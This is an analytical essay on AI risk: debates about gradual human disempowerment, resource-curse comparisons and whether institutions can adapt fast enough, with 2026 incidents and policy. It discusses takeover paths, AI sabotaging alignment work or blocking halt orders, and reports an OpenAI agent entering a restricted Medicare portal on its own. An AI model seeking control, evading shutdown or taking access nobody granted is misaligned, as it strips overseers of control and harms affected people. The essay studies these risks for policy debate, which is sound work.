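History supports a weaker version of the claim that people are protected by being useful. Plantation owners needed their slaves, and Stalin needed the peasants whose grain he seized. A ruler who needs people has a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to keep them free. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight, but pensioners vote, and most workers hope to become pensioners. Usefulness is therefore one of several things that protect people,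 and the argument depends only on its being an important one.

The second premise is that AI and robots will do almost all work better and more cheaply than people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human influence. The two may not go together, because people who lose their jobs gradually have years to object, and at the start they can still strike and vote. Duvenaud expects every politician to promise to protect jobs but find no workable policy for slowing automation.

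### How competition could push people out

Suppose two firms run the same AI. At one, a human manager takes a day to approve each important decision. The other lets the AI decide within a minute. If the approvals seldom improve the decisions, the second firm can undercut the first, and investors will move their money to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to start to see human decisions as inefficient, or even as a security risk.

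People could begin to lose influence well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete first against teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams outcompete them because they are faster, but produce work that reflects their members' values less faithfully, a growing share of important work will drift away from human values, even though people remain on every team.

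Competition is this harsh only where losers don't survive. A monopoly or a state with nuclear weapons can survive for a long time despite being inefficient, and a law that requires every firm in a market to employ human managers puts none of them at a disadvantage within that market. The third premise is therefore strongest for ordinary companies and for rivalry between countries that aren't bound by shared laws.

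### What people would live on without wages

Most people live on what they earn from work. If AI ends that income, they will have to live on property or payments from the state, and both depend on others continuing to respect their claims. Duvenaud compares them to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

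He expects the first phase to be pleasant, with almost every good and service becoming cheaper. He expects trouble later, once the machine economy has doubled so many times that something basic, such as land or energy, becomes scarce. In a hypothetical example, a household spends 20% of its income on land and energy. Its income grows by 5% a year, but the price of land and energy rises by 10% a year because AI companies keep bidding for them. After ten years the household has 39% more to spend on everything else. After about 35 years it can no longer afford the land and energy it started with, even if it buys nothing else.

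A family that owns its land avoids the rising price, but only while the state protects its title. Duvenaud imagines that the government might decide it is criminally decadent for ten or a hundred people to occupy an acre that could support millions of virtual minds, which might seem more deserving. He calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the scenario and admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep collecting a small rent forever. That is a large concession, because a small share of an enormous economy could keep everyone in comfort. The aristocrats' history does show, though, that owning most of an old economy doesn't guarantee a large share of a new one.

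### How culture could turn against people

Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so a creed that told its followers to stop farming would die out when they starved. AI systems can write, argue and pass ideas to each other without needing food, so they could spread ideas that harm people without being harmed themselves.

Tom Davidson, who has written the most detailed criticism of the argument, accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. But he expects humans to keep culture in check with their money, since they will still choose what to watch and buy. He thinks people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish. Kulveit replied under the post that culture largely determines what people want, so having money doesn't protect them from it. His example was anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, which he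 said can influence what Elon Musk thinks although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson answered that Musk remains exceptionally productive, and that an idea that left him constantly addicted to his phone would not catch on.

One commenter recalled that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who argued against its interests, because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. AI would make it easy for both sides to produce witty content. If there is a limit to how engaging content can be, groups that favour human control could compete with 1% of the total budget. But if extra spending keeps buying extra persuasion, the side with 99% wins. Nobody has measured whether such a limit exists for AI much better than today's, so it is hard to either dismiss the cultural part of the argument or rely on it.

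### What a state loses when it stops needing taxpayers

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, and Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, adds that they have needed taxpayers too. He expects that revenue from data centres could replace taxes on people's work. Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but gives his own views, warns that people could be on their way to disempowerment even if they keep voting. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rights that exist only on paper.

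In a hypothetical country, voters want schools that would cost 10 billion a year, and the government would rather not pay for them. The voters threaten a year-long slowdown that would cut their earnings, and therefore the tax they pay on their wages, by a fifth.

| Billions a year | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 80 | 20 |
| Taxes on AI profits | 0 | 360 |
| Other taxes | 20 | 20 |
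| Total revenue | 100 | 400 |
| Revenue lost if workers earn a fifth less | 16 | 4 |
| Revenue lost if AI companies move a tenth of their profits abroad | 0 | 36 |

Before AI, the government agrees to fund the schools because refusing would cost it 16 billion and agreeing costs 10 billion. After AI, agreeing still costs 10 billion but refusing costs only 4 billion, so the government refuses, even though the schools would take just 2.5% of its revenue, down from 10%. It also gains less from the schools, because educated workers no longer bring in much tax. Meanwhile, the AI companies can threaten it with a loss of 36 billion if it doesn't lower their taxes.

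The table leaves out elections. A government that refuses to pay for the schools can still lose office, and nothing in these figures suggests that a vote would count for less. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on this when it says that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. But the vote depends partly on other kinds of leverage, because a government that is tempted to cancel an election has to worry about strikes and disobedient soldiers. It has much less to worry about once its money comes from AI and machines do its policing. The loss of taxpayers' leverage is therefore most dangerous where a government already wants to escape the voters.

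Duvenaud thinks even a well-meaning government might restrict freedom. Today most protesters have to go back to work, but if 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do, he expects that a state that let them all protest freely would collapse. People who live on a fixed pot of state payments would also become rivals. He compares them to baby birds in a nest, where food for one means less for the others. The government would have to decide whose way of life deserved support, and each group would have a reason to argue that the others deserved less. He concedes that this changes if people can jointly win a larger pot. In the invented country they probably could, because revenue has quadrupled. If that government were willing, it could prevent much of the unrest by raising payments, which would cost far less than permanent repression.

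### How far the comparison with oil states holds

The invented country's later budget looks like that of an oil state. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil and Norway about 30%. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, all corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of state revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine use this comparison in their argument about an "intelligence curse". Economists speak of a resource curse because countries rich in oil or minerals often grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor. One reason is that a government funded by oil or minerals gains little from educating its people. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that get their income from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason. Parents may still want human teachers, but that won't help if nobody who could fund the schools has a reason to do so.

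But oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt built welfare states to prevent one. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

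In some ways AI could be worse than oil. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, but automated police could prevent the kind of revolt that frightened rulers into generosity. An oil state also has a reason to develop other industries, because its oil will run out or lose its value, while AI keeps improving. And people can leave an oil state for a country that needs workers, but if every country automates, no such country will be left.

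Yet many of the countries that stand to earn most from AI are already democracies with working courts, so they are more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. AI can also make much of what people want, so generosity would cost a government less. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can overcome the resource curse, but they think few countries have them, and they note that 2024 was the nineteenth consecutive year of declining freedom worldwide. The oil states are good evidence that a government can neglect citizens whose taxes it doesn't need, but weak evidence that an established democracy will.

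### How the losses could become permanent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes culture and politics, and that cultural change alters how people vote and spend. If people lose influence in one system, they become less able to defend themselves in the others. Davidson asks why the three systems wouldn't just as easily keep one another healthy, since they start out fairly healthy. Feedback between the systems strengthens any push, whether helpful or harmful, so it can't explain the decline by itself. The argument works only if AI pushes all three systems in the same direction at about the same time, and harder than voters and consumers push back.

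*The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a research summary whose author had four of the paper's authors as mentors, asks how the loss could last even if engineers knew how to build powerful AI that shuts down when told to. It describes eight paths, which often overlap:

- A few people end up holding all the off-switches.
- The people in charge give up their switches voluntarily, because they have become attached to the AI or fear that someone will trick them into using the switch.
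- Developers under pressure build misaligned AI after all.
- The law gives AI a right not to be shut down, perhaps in a clause that nobody can amend.
- A culture made mostly by AI persuades people that handing over control is right.
- So much depends on the AI that switching it off would be a catastrophe.
- Organisations that use their switches lose to organisations that never do.
- Everyone would be better off stopping together, but they never manage to agree.

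A commenter replied that people have less control to lose than the argument implies. In a liberal democracy, even a majority of citizens can't reliably get a company to turn off a data centre, because the law protects its owner. That is a fair point about how much control people have now, but a majority can still elect a government that will change the law, and several of the eight paths would take that option away too.

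### The objection that this is not a separate danger

One of the eight paths ends with a few people in control and another with misaligned AI, so these two are cases of the other dangers. Davidson thinks every convincing version of gradual disempowerment ends in one of these two ways. He thinks it helps to explain those dangers but is not an important third one.

He accepts that wages may disappear, but points out that people will own the AI by default. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to owners of capital. If it does earn wages, companies can add more AI so cheaply that its pay should fall to little more than the cost of running it. Governments could also tax its income at more than 50%. Competition doesn't require people to give up ownership either. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still keep the profits. The result might be shocking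 inequality, but some people would remain very powerful.

Davidson agrees that governments may stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need, but he finds it hard to picture how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power as well. If engineers have solved alignment, these people can ask truthful, superintelligent advisers whether they are about to lose control. They are few enough to make a deal, and they will face one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. At worst, they could stay in bunkers while their AI systems compete, and come out later to control whatever those systems had won.

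Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to let AI decide could be a grave mistake if it really served their interests. And if AI were somewhat misaligned but didn't seek power, he doubts it would stay misaligned. Millions of copies could work on alignment for years at more than a hundred times human speed. They would probably make progress unless they sabotaged the work, which would make them the familiar power-seeking kind of AI.

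Finally, he would leave most of the work on gradual decline for later. It happens in the open, so people can study it as it develops and use better AI to respond, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may become obvious only when it is too late to stop. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

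### Whom obedient AI would obey

Kulveit's main reply is that much of the most important AI will obey institutions, not the people who nominally run them. For example, Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what these bodies collected and could spend the money. The office still works in the king's name, but he no longer has any real say over taxes or spending. Similarly, AI that serves the American state might leave officials to rubber-stamp its decisions. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

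Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's instructions, and why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goals, such as protecting its people. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that went with it. But that power went to other people, and only after much violence, so the example supports Kulveit's conclusion less than it first seems to.

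A co-author conceded that truthful AI advisers might be enough to prevent the worst, but pointed out that political leaders regularly choose bad advisers and listen to them. Another suggested that leaders might give up power knowingly. A ruler could agree to stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then give his AI full control of what he leaves. Once some rulers accept such bargains, those who care about the longer term may have to do the same to keep up. Better advice wouldn't prevent this, because the rulers already understand the bargain.

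The defenders also doubt that property would protect most people. People who lose their savings won't starve if they can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension might. At the time of the exchange, in 2025, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson replied that such rules also exclude most AI systems, so they favour the people who are allowed to invest. This looks right, and it means the property argument implies concentrated wealth among humans, as he said.

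Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and AI that uses ever more resources for its own purposes without seeking power. People who profit from the AI come to believe that its use of resources is fine, and they avoid AI that tells them otherwise. Countries can't make binding deals because none will let a rival's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify compliance. Eventually more than 99% of what AI produces goes to things that no human values. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he doubted that culture would change so far, partly because radical change often depends on an older generation dying off, and people may live much longer. A defender of the argument answered that old people usually lose influence well before they die.

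### What it costs to keep the final say

Both sides accept that AI could make most people's work unnecessary and leave them with little leverage. They disagree about whether competition puts people at a disadvantage for keeping final control, or only for doing the work themselves. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, treats loss of control as the default outcome even if AI is aligned to its users, because people will voluntarily give it more and more power. Critics reply that obedient AI can work and compete at full speed while a human keeps the right to decide what happens to the proceeds.

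Suppose that firms under final human control and firms without it start with equal shares of the economy. If human control shrinks the first group by a fifth once but doesn't slow its growth afterwards, that group keeps 44% of the economy permanently. If human control instead slows the group's growth to 15% a year while the other firms grow at 20%, its share falls to 10% after about 52 years and keeps shrinking. People could therefore stay in charge despite a one-time loss, but not despite permanently slower growth, unless governments force all firms to accept it.

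One co-author expects safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, and said his real worry is that this gap will be permanent. Competition might then keep companies from aligning AI even if engineers knew how. Davidson would call the result misalignment, and the defenders would call it a failure of institutions. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second identifies what has to change, because another technical advance won't help if competition keeps companies from adopting it. Neither side has measured the performance gap. Until someone does, the defenders have a good argument that most people will lose influence, but a much weaker one that everybody will.

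Anyone who ranks the dangers should also avoid counting the same future twice. A gradual decline that leaves a few owners in charge counts as power concentration, and one that ends with AI pursuing its own goals counts as misalignment. Only the case where AI obeys and still no human has any real control belongs to gradual disempowerment alone, and this is the case that Davidson considers ten times less likely. Even Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one where gradual disempowerment is only partly complete when alignment fails or a faster takeover happens. But Davidson grants that the gradual route to rule by a few works differently from a coup. It involves no plotters, so safeguards against them would not stop it.

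## Whether institutions can adapt in time

Institutions can fail the people they depend on by adapting too slowly. A hospital depends completely on its patients and staff, but it may take two years to replace software that criminals learned to break into last month. Some people think this difference in speed is the greatest danger from AI. Companies release more capable models every few months, while legislatures, courts and regulators usually need years to respond, and harm builds up in the meantime.

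Little's law, a result from queueing theory, makes the claim more precise. The average number of unsolved problems equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the average number of years each takes to solve. If ten new ways to misuse AI appear every year and institutions take two years to deal with each, about twenty are unsolved at any time. If AI progress doubles the arrivals, that number rises to about forty unless institutions become twice as fast. And if twenty arrive each year but institutions can deal with only fifteen, the backlog grows by five every year, even if fifteen is more than they have ever handled before.

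A backlog isn't necessarily a catastrophe, though. People put up with dangerous roads and cigarettes for decades before governments did much about either. Anyone who ranks slow institutions first has to show that some of the unaddressed problems are severe enough, or hard enough to undo, to matter more than a takeover.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) sort responses by where they interrupt the path between a new AI capability and the harm it could lead to. Capability-modifying measures limit what AI can do or who can get it. Adaptation aims to reduce the damage without changing either. It includes avoidance, which makes dangerous uses harder or more costly, defence, which makes them less likely to succeed, and remedy, which limits the damage when they do. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting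 emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a message tailored to one person to trick them into giving access to a computer system, such as an arms manufacturer's.

| Step | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes persuasive emails | Training the model to refuse suspicious requests |
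| Diffusion | A criminal gets access to the model | Selling access only through a monitored service and barring customers who break its rules |
| Use | The criminal sends tailored emails to engineers | Avoidance: hiding staff contact details, and a credible threat of punishment |
| First harm | An email fools an engineer, and the criminal reaches secret files | Defence: staff training, warnings on suspect emails, and a rule that opening sensitive files takes a colleague's approval |
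| Wider impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies the weapon or finds its weaknesses | Remedy: false documents planted among the real ones, and measures to keep that state from hiring engineers who know what the files leave out |

The first measure in the table is weak because it is hard to distinguish fraud from marketing when a model is asked for a persuasive email. Monitored access works only while criminals have no other model to use. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, but two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, limits on development have to cover more developers, including smaller ones, whereas a well-trained engineer will distrust a strange email whichever model wrote it.

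The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. In an invented example, criminals attempt a crime 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $10 million, for an expected loss of $200 million. If avoidance prevents 30% of the attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls to $35 million. But if cheap AI then lets criminals make ten times as many attempts, the loss rises to $350 million. That exceeds the original loss, so defenders have to keep improving for as long as AI does.

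Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. They warn that this cycle may be too slow to stop some harms before they become irreversible. For instance, a government could fairly easily help the first workers who lose their jobs to AI, but would find it much harder to calm a country where mass unemployment had already caused unrest.

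It is also unclear what success would look like. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which proposes ways to measure resilience to advanced AI, notes a tension between preserving an existing system and transforming it. A single resilience score might not distinguish a school that copes with AI by returning to handwritten exams from one that adapts by changing what it teaches. There is also little evidence about what works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested.

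### Why AI might leave society decades to adjust

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions have much more time to adapt than talk of an intelligence explosion implies. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

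"AI as Normal Technology" separates three things that people often lump together as AI progress. Methods, such as new language models, can improve very quickly. Applications take longer, because a product has to do a real job reliably. Adoption is slowest, because people have to change how they work. The productivity gains from electric dynamos took nearly forty years to fully appear in factories after Edison opened his first central power station. Owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing people differently.

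AI applications develop slowly partly because they have to fail in order to improve, a point Ajeya Cotra made to Narayanan in their published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to test a system while its bugs are being fixed. Also, much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each firm.

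The speed at which people took up chatbots is limited evidence that institutions can adapt in time. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% had adopted personal computers after three years. But the 40% includes people who use it only once a month, and a computer cost far more than a free chatbot.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI because organisations adopt it slowly. A robot that stole paperclips when told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" would fail at such errands long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Organisations would give AI more responsibility only as it proved reliable, and more and more human work would consist of supervising it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access to having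 a person approve every decision. They expect that such approval would become a formality, or that organisations requiring it would lose out to less careful competitors.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the earth, then ruled out an impact after taking more measurements. No measurement could settle the chance of nuclear war in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor want research to settle whether the risk of misalignment is real, and want policy to focus on resilience in the meantime. Early warning systems, whistleblower protections and better-defended infrastructure would help however AI develops. They also favour competition and open models, though they concede that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

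The asteroid comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because astronomers could measure YR4's path years before any possible impact, but, as MIRI argues, nobody can safely run the equivalent test for an AI takeover. A 2% chance of impact was also a good reason to look harder, so calling a risk speculative is no guide to how much effort it deserves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects using the "speculative" category in much this way. It also rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it.

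### How the argument fared in 2026

The first part of their argument, that methods can improve quickly, is now hard to dispute. A METR report that Anthropic commissioned estimated that the company's benchmark scores improved as much in the last year as they previously would have in two. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) says that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

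Agents have done less well at longer, vaguer research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The original researchers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed some impressive directions but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data, and left more than half of one budget unspent. The team calls the findings tentative because it tested only two cases and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Models have improved since, but OpenAI's figure for tasks of a few hours doesn't show that they can now manage a project of several months.

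If some parts of research stay slow, Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up the rest. When AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Doing half of the work a hundred times faster only doubles the overall speed, while doing 80% of it that fast makes the whole job about five times as fast, and doing 99% makes it about fifty times as fast. Small disagreements about what AI can't do therefore lead to very different forecasts.

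Later stages of science do seem to be slowing research. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), and nearly half used AI every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if ideas became easier to generate but experiments remained as hard to run.

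Evidence from the job market is less clear. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI was changing employment slowly. Unemployment was still below 5%, and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable. But *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reported research that found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied, mostly because firms hadn't hired people. The researchers named AI only as a possible cause. If AI caused much of the shortfall, adoption has gone further than the unemployment rate suggests.

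Thompson disagreed with them about danger. In their reply, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute titled *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, they conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, so slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. Their case for safety from misuse therefore rests on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares.

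Slow adoption of AI may even hurt, because defenders are usually organisations. If hospitals, schools and power companies take ten years to adopt AI while criminals take ten days, the delay that protects jobs also leaves those organisations exposed. This gap is more worrying if Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption is accurate.

They still prefer resilience to government restrictions on who can build or use powerful AI. They think such restrictions would delay dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They also think that enforcing the restrictions for longer would require increasingly intrusive powers. But they admit that the American government has invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies and local bodies to work together. They expect officials to resort to harsher and less effective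 measures if they don't get better at ordinary policymaking.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sounded more urgent by November, when they launched a research organisation called STABL. They wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change". The 2025 essay had argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions. The two statements are compatible, since one is about controlling AI and the other is about living with its effects. But the view that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose is fairly close to the fear that institutions are too slow.

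### Where institutions fell behind

Computer security has the best data on this gap. By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

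Finding a security flaw in software can now be much quicker than getting it fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covered a critical VulnCheck review that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, only about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. The true share could be higher, because some reports may be recent and some fixes may be missing from the ledger. Even so, defenders benefit from a list of thousands of flaws only if they have time to work through it.

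Big companies can find the time to fix security flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any previous full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026). It has a large staff and can send updates straight to its customers' machines, unlike two volunteers who maintain a free software library in the evenings. Volunteers lack time partly because they lack money and people, which governments could provide faster than they could rewrite the law.

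An institution also can't respond to something it doesn't know about. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's individual records.

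The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long" but called the direct effects minor (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and texts that showed delays on the government's side too. The incident did little harm, but for twelve weeks the agency responsible for the portal couldn't repair the weakness or check for other intruders, because OpenAI, the only organisation that could have alerted it, hadn't done so. A legal deadline for reporting such intrusions would be an unusually easy way for institutions to adapt.

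In the United States, Congress had passed none of its three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law, which means no earlier than mid-2028. If AI kept improving at the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, it would improve as much in those 18 months as it once did in three years.

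Narayanan and Kapoor point out that state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them. Existing rules for medicine, aviation and finance also apply whether or not a company uses AI. But the United States has no federal law for the most capable models themselves. That gap matters more to people who fear a takeover than to people who fear biased hiring software.

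The White House moved faster but agreed to much less. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI were among those who signed its "morally binding" commitment of 29 September, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) identifies as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes its four steps as voluntary. They include stronger internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

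An agreement like this takes little time to reach because it is not binding. It could still be useful, since companies that already have auditors and working controls could comply with a later law sooner. But it relies on each company to act on bad news about itself, and it would be premature to call it a success for fast institutions before an auditor has delayed a profitable release.

### Where they moved quickly

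The American government has sometimes influenced the release of an AI model without a new law. Leicht recounts in *Locked Down* that Anthropic negotiated with the administration over several rounds before releasing its model Fable 5. The company had to explain and demonstrate its classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests, and officials were eventually satisfied. Leicht notes that the same approach can't work for open models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifiers.

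Security experts have also adapted to powerful tools before. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that programs called fuzzers, which feed software unexpected inputs, have long found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download fuzzers, but defenders used them better because they knew their own systems and could test those systems more deeply. Companies also began to pay outsiders who reported flaws, and made updates easier to install. The transition was painful, and for a while teenagers could knock major websites offline, but society adapted without restricting who could own a computer.

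AI can now help remove whole classes of software flaws instead of fixing them one at a time. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) compares this with the 20 person-years that experts once needed to verify a single operating system kernel. Each proof covers only certain properties, but even a cleverer attacker can't get around a property that has been proven.

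Governments and companies can coordinate quickly when they agree on the threat. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that three American security bodies issued a joint statement in early December on recent advances in breaking codes. Eight large companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers shouldn't be able to break. Making the move is harder than urging it, because every bank, hospital and ministry has to find and replace its old encryption, which could take years.

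Rules for self-driving cars kept up better. American regulators kept the rules light, but they required evidence and could withdraw a company's licence. Cruise lost its licence and later its business, while the more cautious Waymo became the leader. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where regulators were slow and competition pushed companies towards more aggressive feeds. When a car hits someone, it is usually clear which company was responsible, but researchers still argue about whether an algorithm made a teenager depressed. Institutions are therefore likely to adapt better to AI that crashes cars or deletes files than to AI that gradually changes what people believe.

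### Whether good institutions would contain the other dangers

The strongest case for ranking slow institutions as the greatest danger is that good institutions would prevent the other two disasters. They would stop companies from training AI they couldn't control, find hidden loyalties in AI systems before an army bought them, and keep any president or chief executive from commanding an AI workforce alone. On this view, misaligned AI and ambitious people are permanent hazards, and how dangerous they are depends on how good the institutions are.

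The standard objection to relying on adaptation is that institutions may learn from harm too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a government needs three months to hear about a failure, a year to agree on a law and eighteen months to put it into force. The law can prevent only disasters that come at least 33 months after the failure. If an intelligence explosion takes AI from manageable to uncontrollable in six months, the law arrives more than two years late. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts, much as they break up monopolies, but this remedy assumes that people still control the government.

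Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the six months. They expect a dangerous system to fail in small ways first, because people will give it power only gradually. The incidents of 2026 partly support them, since the agents failed early and visibly without causing a catastrophe. But OpenAI's agent got into non-public Medicare files on its own, and giving AI power gradually can't restrain an agent that takes access nobody gave it. A small failure also doesn't help much if the people who could act on it learn about it twelve weeks later.

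Some preparation works even without warning. Hospitals can keep backup power, banks can limit what any program may transfer, and AI companies can install automatic cut-offs. OpenAI can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). That is fast enough for many accidents, but somebody first has to notice the problem and give the order. An AI trying to take over would try to prevent both. Such measures would make a takeover attempt harder and might stop a clumsy one, but they would probably only delay an AI far more capable than its defenders.

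Institutions could therefore stop a sudden takeover only if they act before it starts, by deciding which systems companies may train. Bernardi and colleagues would class that as limiting capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly oppose it. So "good institutions would contain misaligned AI" can describe either a world with widely available AI and strong defences or a world where governments can forbid companies from training the AI, and the two are incompatible. Someone who expects years of visible failures can reasonably choose the defences. If the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover, only the power to forbid would help, and governments would have to use it on the basis of forecasts that many people don't believe.

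In a human takeover, the institution that has to adapt may be the one taking power. Checks on power are also slow partly on purpose. A court that takes a year to approve new emergency powers holds back an honest government in a crisis as well as a dishonest one. Making institutions faster is therefore useful mainly where speed doesn't require giving the decision to fewer people, as with reporting deadlines, money for repairs and independent auditors.

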